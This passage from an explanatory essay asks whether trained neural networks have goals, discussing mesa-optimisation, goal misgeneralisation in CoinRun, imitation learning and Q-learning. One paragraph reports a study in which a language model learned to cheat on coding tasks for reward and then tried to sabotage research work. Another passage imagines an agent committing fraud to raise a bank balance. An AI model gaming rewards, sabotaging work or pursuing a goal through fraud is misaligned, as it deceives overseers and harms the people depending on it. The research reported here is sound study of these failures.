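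Plenty of ordinary statistical methods resemble human thinking, so a neural network's slight resemblance to a brain is a poor reason to ascribe goals to it, though some people are tempted to. The lasso, for example, is a form of regression that adds to the squared error a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. In the simplest case, with standardised and uncorrelated variables, it moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.5, coefficients of 3 and 0.4 become 2.5 and 0, so the second variable drops out of the formula. This resembles what psychologists call sensory gating, in which the brain suppresses irrelevant stimuli.

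Two other methods combine many models. Bagging fits the same kind of model to many random resamples of the data and averages the predictions. Boosting fits each new model to the errors of the earlier ones, which resembles predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly corrects its own predictions. Hardly anyone would conclude that a lasso regression or a boosted model has goals, so a loose resemblance to the brain is a poor reason to say that a neural network has them. But these are all supervised learning methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether a system that acts has goals.

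### What a function can do

Premise 1 is true of most neural networks once training has ended, but it is also true of many other things. A conventional chess program takes in a position and returns a move, so it computes a function, even if it examines a million continuations on the way. In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, no matter how it is calculated. The pairing has no goals, but the computer that evaluates it can have properties that the pairing lacks, such as using electricity. Whether the running system has goals depends on which function it computes, and perhaps on how it computes it.

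*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* raises a similar problem for the statistical picture. It grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, are almost identical to those for fitting a statistical model, but it argues that training is often more like teaching mathematics to a student. In one common procedure, engineers first train a network on images without labels, for example by making it reconstruct missing parts. They then use labelled images to fit a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs. The first stage produces a way of representing images that is useful for many tasks, rather than an approximation of the final classification rule.

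The essay also describes an experiment that joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them. The combined network worked nearly as well as the originals, so two very different loss functions had apparently led to similar internal representations. The comparison with a student is the kind of language McDermott distrusted, and having a skill is different from having a goal. But the experiment suggests that someone can know a network's loss function and still know rather little about what the network has learned.

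Premise 2 seems obvious partly because people picture a simple function, such as y = 2x + 1, and it makes no sense to ask what goal that function has. But a function can also take a map of a maze, including the positions of a mouse and a piece of cheese, and return the first step of the shortest route between them. If the cheese is three steps away by the left corridor and five by the right, the function returns "left". If someone walls off the left corridor, it returns "right". Anyone who knows that the steps lead to the cheese can predict the outputs even for new mazes. A mouse that this function steers is therefore goal-directed in the sense defined above.

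A programmer could in principle store all the answers in a table. On a 5-by-5 grid where each square is either wall or floor, there are 2²⁵ layouts, or about 34 million. Including the positions of the mouse and the cheese, the table could need up to 20 billion entries. A procedure that searches for the shortest route needs only a few dozen lines of code. A small network cannot store the whole table, so if training makes it accurate on nearly all mazes, it must have learned something more compact, possibly a search for routes.

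Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition the spam filter is not an optimiser, although an optimising procedure chose its weights. But training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, a possibility they called mesa-optimisation. The network's objective might differ from the one the engineers used to train it. The paper reported no experiments.

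*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of learned planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Nobody had programmed the network to search ahead, but the researchers could read from its internal activity where the player would later go and which way it would push the boxes. When they altered this activity, the player's behaviour changed to match the altered plan. The network also did better when it had extra computing time before it moved. This is strong evidence of planning, though only in a single puzzle, and it does not show that the network contains an objective of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues described.

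Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about all functions, unless "want" refers only to feelings. A particular model may still lack goals. A spam filter and a route-finder are both functions, and one has to study a model to learn which it resembles.

### The score used in training

Premise 3 wrongly equates the score that engineers use in training with the outcome, if any, that the trained system pursues. Training compared the spam filter's candidate weights by counting mistakes, but the finished rule, 2x₁ + x₂ > 5, contains no count of mistakes. The loss function usually plays no part after training, so if a finished system steers towards some outcome, we have to look for the explanation in what it learned.

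It also doesn't matter much who chose the objective. The passengers choose a self-driving car's destination, but the car still heads there and takes another street if roadworks block the usual one. Premise 3 would be more persuasive if trained systems reliably pursued what their designers had rewarded, because then one could at least trace every goal to a person. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that trained systems sometimes pursue something else.

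Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. A computer can generate as many levels as the researchers like, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising a few.

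Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play a video game from its pixels. During training, a coin worth 10 points always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

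During training, two different goals would have earned exactly the same reward:

| Goal | Reward in training levels | Reward in test levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 10 | 10 if the character happens to touch the coin on the way, otherwise 0 |

The test levels separate the two goals, but the success rate alone can mislead because the agent can collect the coin without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often the character would get the coin merely in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. The agent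 didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after passing it.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. If the agent got little reward because it fell into lava, that would be a failure of capability instead.

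Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through a level, τ. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device", a policy d that isn't optimising anything. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, using weights η that represent how plausible each possibility was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

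A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets low reward in the new environment and the first number is larger than the second, on average over its paths there.

As an invented example, suppose the only candidate goals are the coin and the right-hand end, and that both are equally plausible beforehand. An agent pursuing the coin would take the observed path with probability 0.001, and one pursuing the right-hand end would take it with probability 0.2. The agent explanation then scores 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1005. If the device explanation scores 0.01, the agent explanation scores about ten times higher. Given the agent explanation, the probability that the goal is the right-hand end is 0.1/0.1005, or more than 99%. Langosco and colleagues calculated such numbers in a small grid world, but for CoinRun they relied mainly on how the agents behaved.

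Their Keys and Chests experiment is better evidence of a goal than CoinRun, where a sceptic could say that always going right is a habit and hardly deserves to be called a goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses each key to open one chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though this delayed its rewards. No fixed direction of travel could explain this, because the mazes varied. The description "it collects keys" is a much better guide to the agent's behaviour than the reward function is.

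This goal is hard to attribute to the designers, because they didn't reward collecting keys. They didn't reward moving right in CoinRun either. Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of a single CoinRun system, trained with the same reward function, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The "actor", which chose the actions, had learned to move right, while the "critic", which estimated future reward during training, had learned to value a particular location.

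These results also show a limit of Domingos's argument that learning algorithms discard solutions that make no progress towards the goal. In CoinRun's training levels, going right always led to the coin, so the algorithm would not discard that solution. His advice to check the results is more useful here, because a small change to the training levels can reduce the problem. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to pursue the coin itself. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the coin didn't have to appear everywhere during training. Agents that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in it. However, someone has to think of moving the coin first.

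### Reward as a cause of learning

Alex Turner drew a more general lesson in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner pointed out that reward is first of all a number that the training procedure uses to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to it. Researchers often said that a reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its reward, but a network rewarded for reaching coins may end up seeking coins, or right-hand walls, without ever aiming at the reward itself. On this view, premise 3 is wrong about where to find the machine's goal.

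Turner was writing when game-playing agents were still standard examples. Experiments with language models have since supported part of his argument and complicated another part. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating would earn a reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in other situations, such as by trying to sabotage work on a research project. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared.

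The rewards were the same in both cases, so they can't by themselves explain what the model learned to do elsewhere. This fits Turner's account well. However, a model that cheats on a test exploits the scoring method, which is much closer to pursuing reward than walking past a coin is. Turner gives good reasons not to assume that reward becomes a system's goal, but they don't show that it never can.

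### Agents built from functions

Zack M. Davis, a programmer, defends the statistical picture unusually well in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024). The long phrase in the title is his name for neural networks, and he calls reinforcement learning "success-antecedent computation boosting". These names apply McDermott's renaming test on a larger scale and make readers think about what the methods do.

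In his list of reasons why advanced AI might kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that training a system on an exact loss function doesn't make it represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in new conditions. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without making them care about it. Davis agrees that training doesn't put the loss function inside the model, but he can't see why anyone would expect it to.

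Davis's example is a line fitted to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5). Minimising the squared errors gives y = 2.5x − 0.5, while minimising the absolute errors gives y = 2.5x. The choice of loss changes the line, but neither equation contains an instruction to keep errors small. It would be odd to describe either line as a failed attempt to create something that cares about errors. Davis thinks the same is true of a neural network, which is a more complicated curve. Its outputs interpolate the training data, meaning they fill the gaps between the examples, so he says that "the model is the dataset". On this view, a loss function implies nothing until we say what data it applies to.

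On this view, the CoinRun failure follows from the training data. In every training level, going right led to a reward, so the network learned to go right. The remedies worked by changing the data. Someone who had looked carefully at the training levels could have predicted the failure without any theory of the agent's goals.

But data often leave several possibilities open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" fitted the training data perfectly. In the 102 trials where the red line was not in its way, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Something besides the data must have favoured colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour substitutes that are simpler than the intended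 goal or that the agent encounters more often. "Interpolation" is also a poor description of behaviour in a situation unlike any in the training data, where it is useful to know what the agent tends to pursue.

In his second argument, Davis expects people to build agents deliberately, with fitted functions as components. He thinks this is more likely than an agent forming secretly inside a fitted function. His example is AlphaGo, in which one network estimates how promising each move is, and another estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. In the self-play version of this design, the program then adjusts the first network to match the moves the search ranked highest, and the second to match the results of the games.

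Neither network needs to have a goal for the whole system to play to win. Davis quotes an engineer, Jack Gallagher, who compared the search for agents inside networks to insisting that a car's wheels must be made of little cars. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a capable system must contain a capable agent. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the Sokoban network learned to plan without an attached search procedure, and Davis concedes that he can't rule out agents inside networks, since functions are so general.

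The disagreement affects how an engineer would look for planning in a system. If people assembled the agent from parts, the engineer can read the code and find the search procedure and the quantity it is designed to increase. Planning that developed inside a network won't be visible in the code, so the engineer has to study the network's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did. On either view, it makes sense to say that the whole system has a goal.

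Davis doesn't think that understanding the mathematics makes such systems safe. He imagines one like AlphaGo that acts in the real world and learns which actions increase the money in a bank account. If its search found that fraud increased the balance, the system would commit more fraud. The function inside it would be predicting the balance, just as its builders had fitted it to do.

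## What changes when outputs affect later inputs

The bank-account system that Davis imagined has an ordinary fitted function inside it, but the system's actions change the balances that the function later has to predict. The spam filter has no such influence. It satisfies four assumptions that usually accompany the statistical picture:

- All emails, past and future, come from one fixed distribution.
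- Outputs are one-shot, so flagging one email has no effect on the next.
- The total loss adds up email by email, and each part of it depends on a single verdict.
- Training is separate from use. Engineers choose the weights first and run the filter afterwards.

Guarantees such as Vapnik's margin depend on these conditions, and so does the impression that a model only describes the world. But none of the conditions is part of the definition of a fitted function.

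### A learner that chooses its own data

A learning problem can drop the assumption of a fixed data distribution and keep the other statistical assumptions. In Barto and Dietterich's example, a person walking around with a mobile phone chooses where to stand, and therefore which signal readings she gets. Her choices are still one-shot, because standing in the kitchen doesn't change the signal on the balcony.

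A learner that chooses its own data has a problem that the spam filter never has. Suppose the walker has measured three bars of signal in the kitchen and has never tried the balcony, where she would get five. If she always goes to the best place she knows, she will never learn that the balcony is better. The simplest remedy is to usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes pick one at random. If the walker picks at random for one call in ten, and these are the only two places, she will try the balcony about once in twenty calls.

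Researchers call this the conflict between exploration and exploitation. In his handbook article *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto treats it as a key difference between reinforcement learning and other kinds of learning, though he allows that a supervised learner faces the same conflict if it influences which examples it sees. He reports that some researchers class reinforcement learning as supervised, because a reward is a kind of supervision, and that others class it as unsupervised, because a reward is not a label. He sees some truth in both views but thinks reinforcement learning is neither.

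### A copied driver

The next assumption to drop is that outputs don't affect later inputs. Suppose engineers record a good driver, with the car's position on the road as x and the driver's steering as y, and fit a function to the pairs. This is a form of supervised learning that researchers call behavioural cloning. Tests on more recordings of the same driver might show an error rate of 1%. Once the engineers connect the function to the steering wheel, each output helps determine the next input.

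In Barto and Dietterich's example, the car's right wheels are on the edge of the highway, the function gives the wrong steering angle, and the car leaves the road. The human driver never did this, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The function still returns a steering angle, but the data give no reason to expect a good one. A function that is right for 99.99% of the driver's own positions could still crash the car.

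A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the trip have 100 steps, and let the function err with probability 0.01 at each step while the car is on course. If errors have no after-effects, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Now suppose that a single error puts the car off course for good, and count every step from then on as an error. The car is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the expected count is

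$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) = 100 - \frac{0.99\,(1 - 0.99^{100})}{0.01} \approx 37$$

The average combines two very different kinds of trip. A little over a third finish without any error, and the rest spend about 59 steps off course. Both calculations use the same function, with the same error rate on the recordings, and differ only in whether the function's mistakes affect its later inputs.

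Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on such losses. They pointed out that researchers usually treated imitation as standard supervised learning, which assumes i.i.d. inputs, even though the learned policy affects the inputs it will be tested on. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε, where the loss at each step is at most 1. This is because the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most Tε, and an error can spoil at most T steps.

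| Error rate | Steps | Expected errors without after-effects | Expected errors if the first is permanent | Limit T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

The limit for the copied driver is 100, which is uninformative because the trip has only 100 steps. The limit becomes informative when errors are rare. The last two rows show the quadratic growth, since doubling the trip's length roughly quadruples the expected number of errors.

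The first error can do a lot of damage even if it isn't permanent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. A second mistake can cancel the first in this example, but Kääriäinen's formula still gives about 29 errors with the driver's numbers.

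### Letting the learner drive

Engineers had tried to fix this problem long before anyone proved the limit. According to Barto and Dietterich, the ALVINN project, described by Dean Pomerleau in 1991, used knowledge of driving to create artificial training examples, including some with the car far off the road. This works if the engineers can predict which situations the car will get into.

Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner find those situations itself. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), alternates between training and use:

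1. The expert drives, and the engineers fit a policy to the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these answers to the data, fit a new policy to everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

If the first policy drifts onto the verge, the second will be trained on examples of how to steer back onto the road. The resulting policy is still a fitted function, like the copied driver, and each round of fitting is ordinary supervised learning. But we can now predict the car's behaviour better by assuming that it tends to return to the road. With the first policy, that assumption failed once the car had drifted off.

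The guarantee also improves. Let u be the largest number of bad steps that a single wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. The policy takes at most about uTε more bad steps than the expert, a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the trip, T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself encounters. If an expert could always get the car back on course within three steps, an error rate of 0.01 would mean about 3 bad steps in 100 instead of 37. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

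Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods in both. The drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout and judge situations that the expert would never have got into. Robotics researchers still use the method, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

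### How fast the errors grow

Later work suggests that the quadratic limit is too pessimistic for some tasks and too optimistic for others.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which plain copying works much better than the limit suggests. Ross and Bagnell's limit holds ε fixed while the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which might reduce ε. Foster and colleagues fitted policies with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the expert's action. An expert action that the policy considered almost impossible therefore costs a great deal. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they showed that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

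$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the largest total reward anyone could get. The length of the task doesn't appear, except through R. If each step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length and so does the limit, but only in proportion. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, length makes no difference.

The result assumes that the candidates include the expert's policy and that the learner uses one policy for the whole task, not a separate one for each step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, longer tasks didn't make the copies worse. Foster and colleagues still think that letting the learner act during training probably helps in practice, for reasons that existing theory is not fine-grained enough to explain.

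Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are quantities, such as steering angles, rather than choices among a few buttons. This can happen even if the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away when nobody interferes. Their proof considers two possible worlds that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. In each world, the expert's corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would destabilize it in the other world. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but would copy the expert poorly. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert closely must therefore go badly wrong in one of them.

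Engineers have ways around this. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that without chunking, errors can grow as fast as 2ᴴ over H steps, or 1,024-fold over ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that copying works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, which fits the experience with ALVINN and DAgger.

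*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, advises engineers to look for the causes of failed imitation in the coverage of the data, the training choices and the shift in situations "rather than supervised learning itself", so these failures are not an argument against fitted functions. It also warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task. Someone who takes the statistical view judges a model by this kind of loss, and so can be right that the model is a fitted function and still be wrong about how well the car will drive.

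### Rewards that arrive later

So far there has been an expert to say which action is right, and one could score each action on its own. Many tasks offer neither. Researchers describe them with a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states s, each a complete description of the current situation;
- a set of actions a that are available in each state;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
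- the reward r that follows each action.

The word "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy may give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. The aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

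The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

The return is still a sum, like the spam filter's total loss, but a single reward may depend on every action before it, whereas each part of the spam filter's loss depends on one verdict. Minsky named the resulting difficulty the credit-assignment problem in 1961. In chess, for example, the problem is to work out which of forty moves deserve credit for a win.

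An agent is in a corridor, with a door one step to its right and a key three steps to its left. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, but only if the agent has the key. Nothing else gives a reward. The shortest successful route is three moves left to the key and four moves right to the door, so the reward comes on the seventh move. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

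| Moves made | Position | Has key | Best move | Value of the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start | no | left | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 left of start | no | left | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2 left of start | no | left | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3 left of start | yes | right | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2 left of start | yes | right | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 left of start | yes | right | 0.90 |
| 6 | start | yes | right | 1.00 |

The state has to include whether the agent has the key as well as its position, because the best move from the start is to go left if it doesn't have the key and right if it does. Picking up the key earns no reward, but the agent can expect a higher return once it has the key, so the values rise along the way. Trying the door first would waste two moves and reduce the return to 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

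Now suppose the agent can also end the game at once for a reward of 0.3. With γ = 0.9, it should still fetch the key, because the route to the door is worth 0.53. With γ = 0.8, that route is worth only 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, so the agent should take the 0.3. A program that scored each action only by its immediate reward would never fetch the key. Barto lists giving up a reward now for a larger one later among the main features of reinforcement learning.

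### Q-learning

The table could come from a calculation by someone who knows the corridor. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, finds the same values by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

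This resembles the temporal-difference rule that attracted researchers in the 1990s. The new part is the maximum over a′, which assumes that the agent will take the best action it knows of in the next state. Because the estimates are for actions, the agent can choose by comparing them and doesn't need to know where each action leads.

In the corridor, all estimates start at 0, so the agent wanders until it happens to reach the door with the key. With α = 1, the estimate for that last step to the right becomes 1. If the agent then keeps taking the direct route, each trip updates the estimate for one step earlier. On the second trip, the estimate for the step before the last becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, the one before that becomes 0.81, and on the seventh, the estimate for the first step to the left becomes 0.53. The agent has now learned to walk away from the door to get the key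 it needs, although it was never rewarded for touching the key.

The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The first condition is why exploration matters so much here.

This kind of learning also removes the separation between training and use. Barto and Dietterich write that the active learner acquires knowledge while using it. If someone moves the key to another square, a program that has stopped learning will still walk to the old place, while one that continues to learn and explore will eventually correct its estimates. Both programs follow the same kind of table, with at most 20 numbers (five positions, with or without the key, and two directions). The second is easier to describe by the outcome it brings about, because that description still holds after the key moves. Stricter tests for agency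 might exclude both.

### Actions as labels

Reinforcement learning researchers could still use a statistical description when studying systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. Barto and Dietterich end their chapter by calling both supervised and reinforcement learning "statistical processes" that learn a function from samples. In supervised learning the function is a classifier or predictor, and in reinforcement learning it is a policy or an estimate of value. Others went further and tried to turn reinforcement learning problems into supervised learning problems.

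Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, wanted to use the best classification methods of the day in reinforcement learning. One such method was the support vector machine, which separates classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, gives the steps. The program starts with a simulator and any policy, even a random one. For each of a few thousand sample states, it tries every action in the simulator, follows the current policy afterwards, and averages each action's return over many runs. It labels the state with the action that did clearly best, trains a classifier on the labelled states, and uses that classifier as the new policy. Then it repeats the process.

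One test used a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a target a kilometre away. The state was six numbers, including the handlebar angle, the bicycle's tilt and the direction of the target. Fifty times a second, the classifier assigned the state to one of five classes, each a combination of turning the handlebars and leaning. Someone who saw only the classifier would find six numbers going in and a label coming out, much as in the digit reader, and would not see the bicycle ride to its destination.

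Both views can be correct because of what the labels record. In the digit reader, the label 7 records what a person saw in the picture. In the bicycle's training data, the label "turn left" records which action led to the best results in simulated futures, with rewards for getting closer to the target. The classifier learned only the labels, but whoever made them had already taken the consequences of each action into account.

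The distribution of inputs still mattered in the bicycle example. Lagoudakis and Parr needed about 5,000 sample states when they spread them evenly over all possibilities, but 1,000 could be enough when they chose states that the new policy was likely to visit.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance* (Langford and Zadrozny, 2005) supplied a theory. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that lists such methods, had put Lagoudakis and Parr's work among those without a guarantee. Langford and Zadrozny split a task of T steps into T classification problems, one for each step. Each problem is to choose the action with the highest expected reward, given what the earlier classifiers chose and assuming that all later actions are perfect. They proved that the policy's total shortfall in reward is exactly the sum of the classifiers' shortfalls.

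In the corridor with a limit of seven moves and no discount, the policy can earn the reward of 1 only by going left first, because the route takes nine moves if it goes right first. So the first classifier's correct output is "left", and the loss for a mistake is 1. If each of the seven classifiers has a 0.01 probability of error when the earlier ones were right, the policy loses 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07, of the reward on average.

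The result is exact, but it assumes that the right labels are available. Langford and Zadrozny explicitly deny that "reinforcement learning is classification", because someone still has to find out how past actions relate to future rewards. They also admit that their analysis leaves out exploration and the supply of training examples. They give the example of an agent travelling to a conference in Bonn on its first trip abroad, whose past experiences can hardly come from the same distribution as the trip.

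Researchers in this tradition seemed comfortable using both vocabularies. Li, Bulitko and Greiner write in *Focus of Attention* that "the agent acquires a policy by learning a classifier". They used "classifier" to describe how the policy worked and what methods could produce it, and didn't treat the word as a reason to doubt that there was an agent.

### Four systems under both descriptions

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the result of a game from a given position. The program looked at every legal move for its dice and chose the one leading to the position with the best estimate. It learned by temporal differences from games against itself. TD-Gammon had no expert games to copy, so the sceptic can't say that any goal in its play belonged to experts, as with the Go network of 2014. Barto and Dietterich report that human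 experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its policy. They probably wouldn't have done so unless they saw its moves as attempts to win, or at least as moves that tended to win.

The Atari system that Mnih and colleagues built in 2013 trained a network with Q-learning. For each remembered move, the training program calculated r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and adjusted the weights to bring the network's estimate closer to it. This is regression with a squared error, but the targets aren't fixed as they are in ordinary regression. They depend partly on the network's own estimates, so they change as the weights change. Barto notes that this makes such methods harder to analyse, and that there are known cases in which Q-learning with a fitted function fails to converge.

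The loss function in this system measures how accurate the network's estimates are, but training on it produces behaviour that raises the game score. Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's estimate over time in *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the program's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy had gone. The fitted function was predicting points that the program was about to earn by its own actions.

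The two kinds of training can be compared in AlphaGo, because DeepMind's researchers applied both to one network. They first fitted it to the moves of strong human players, as they had done with a network in 2014. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted the weights to make winning more likely. Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Both networks computed the same kind of function, from a position to a probability for each move. But after the adjustment, asking what would win became a more useful way to predict the network's moves than asking what a strong human would play.

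Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, comes closest to the spam filter in its training. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a fixed set of recorded games. Each record lists the states, the actions and, at every step, the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the next action from this information, without any trial and error. To use it, someone enters a high number as the reward still to come, and the system carries out the actions the network predicts.

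In one test, a game much like the corridor, an agent got a reward at a door only if it had picked up a key much earlier. The records came from agents that moved at random and mostly failed, so a network that copied them would mostly fail too. Decision Transformer succeeded far more often because the user asked for a reward of 1, and the few successful records showed what agents had done when the reward still to come was 1.

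While engineers fit this model, all four assumptions hold well enough. The records don't change, the network's predictions have no effect on them, the loss is a sum over separate predictions, and the weights are final before anyone uses the system. Someone who read only the training code would see ordinary supervised learning. They would have to read the separate code that connects the network to the game to learn that the outputs are moves and that each move changes the next input.

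## Predictors that change what they predict

The researchers who connected Decision Transformer to a game knew that its outputs would be moves. Engineers also build ordinary classifiers and regressions with no game or robot in mind, but these models' outputs can still affect what happens next, because people or other programs act on them.

### Advertisements on a search page

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing auctions ad space on its results pages. Advertisers bid an amount per click, a statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad, and Bing ranks the ads by bid times probability. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for an ad with an estimated 3% chance of a click, and another bids $1 for an ad with an 8% chance. The scores are 0.06 and 0.08, so the lower bid wins.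 The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, which is 75 cents per click.

The click model is a fitted function, like the spam filter, but its estimates help determine which ads people see, and therefore which clicks occur. The estimates also have slower effects. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to a competitor. Advertisers change their bids when they see what their money bought. The clicks also become training data for the next model.

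In such a system, a more accurate model can make the results worse. Bottou and colleagues considered giving the click model a new input for the second ad on a page, namely the estimated click probability of the ad above it. They took three hours of Bing data and calculated how often users clicked on the second ad:

| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
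| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, people clicked the second ad more often when it was below a strong top ad, but within each of the last two columns they clicked it less often. The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, while a strong top ad takes clicks away from the one below it. If so, the new input would make the model more accurate and lower its estimates for second ads on commercial searches. The program would then move some of these ads to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money. The differences within the columns are small enough to be due to chance, so the table is better evidence that such data can mislead than that the effect is real.

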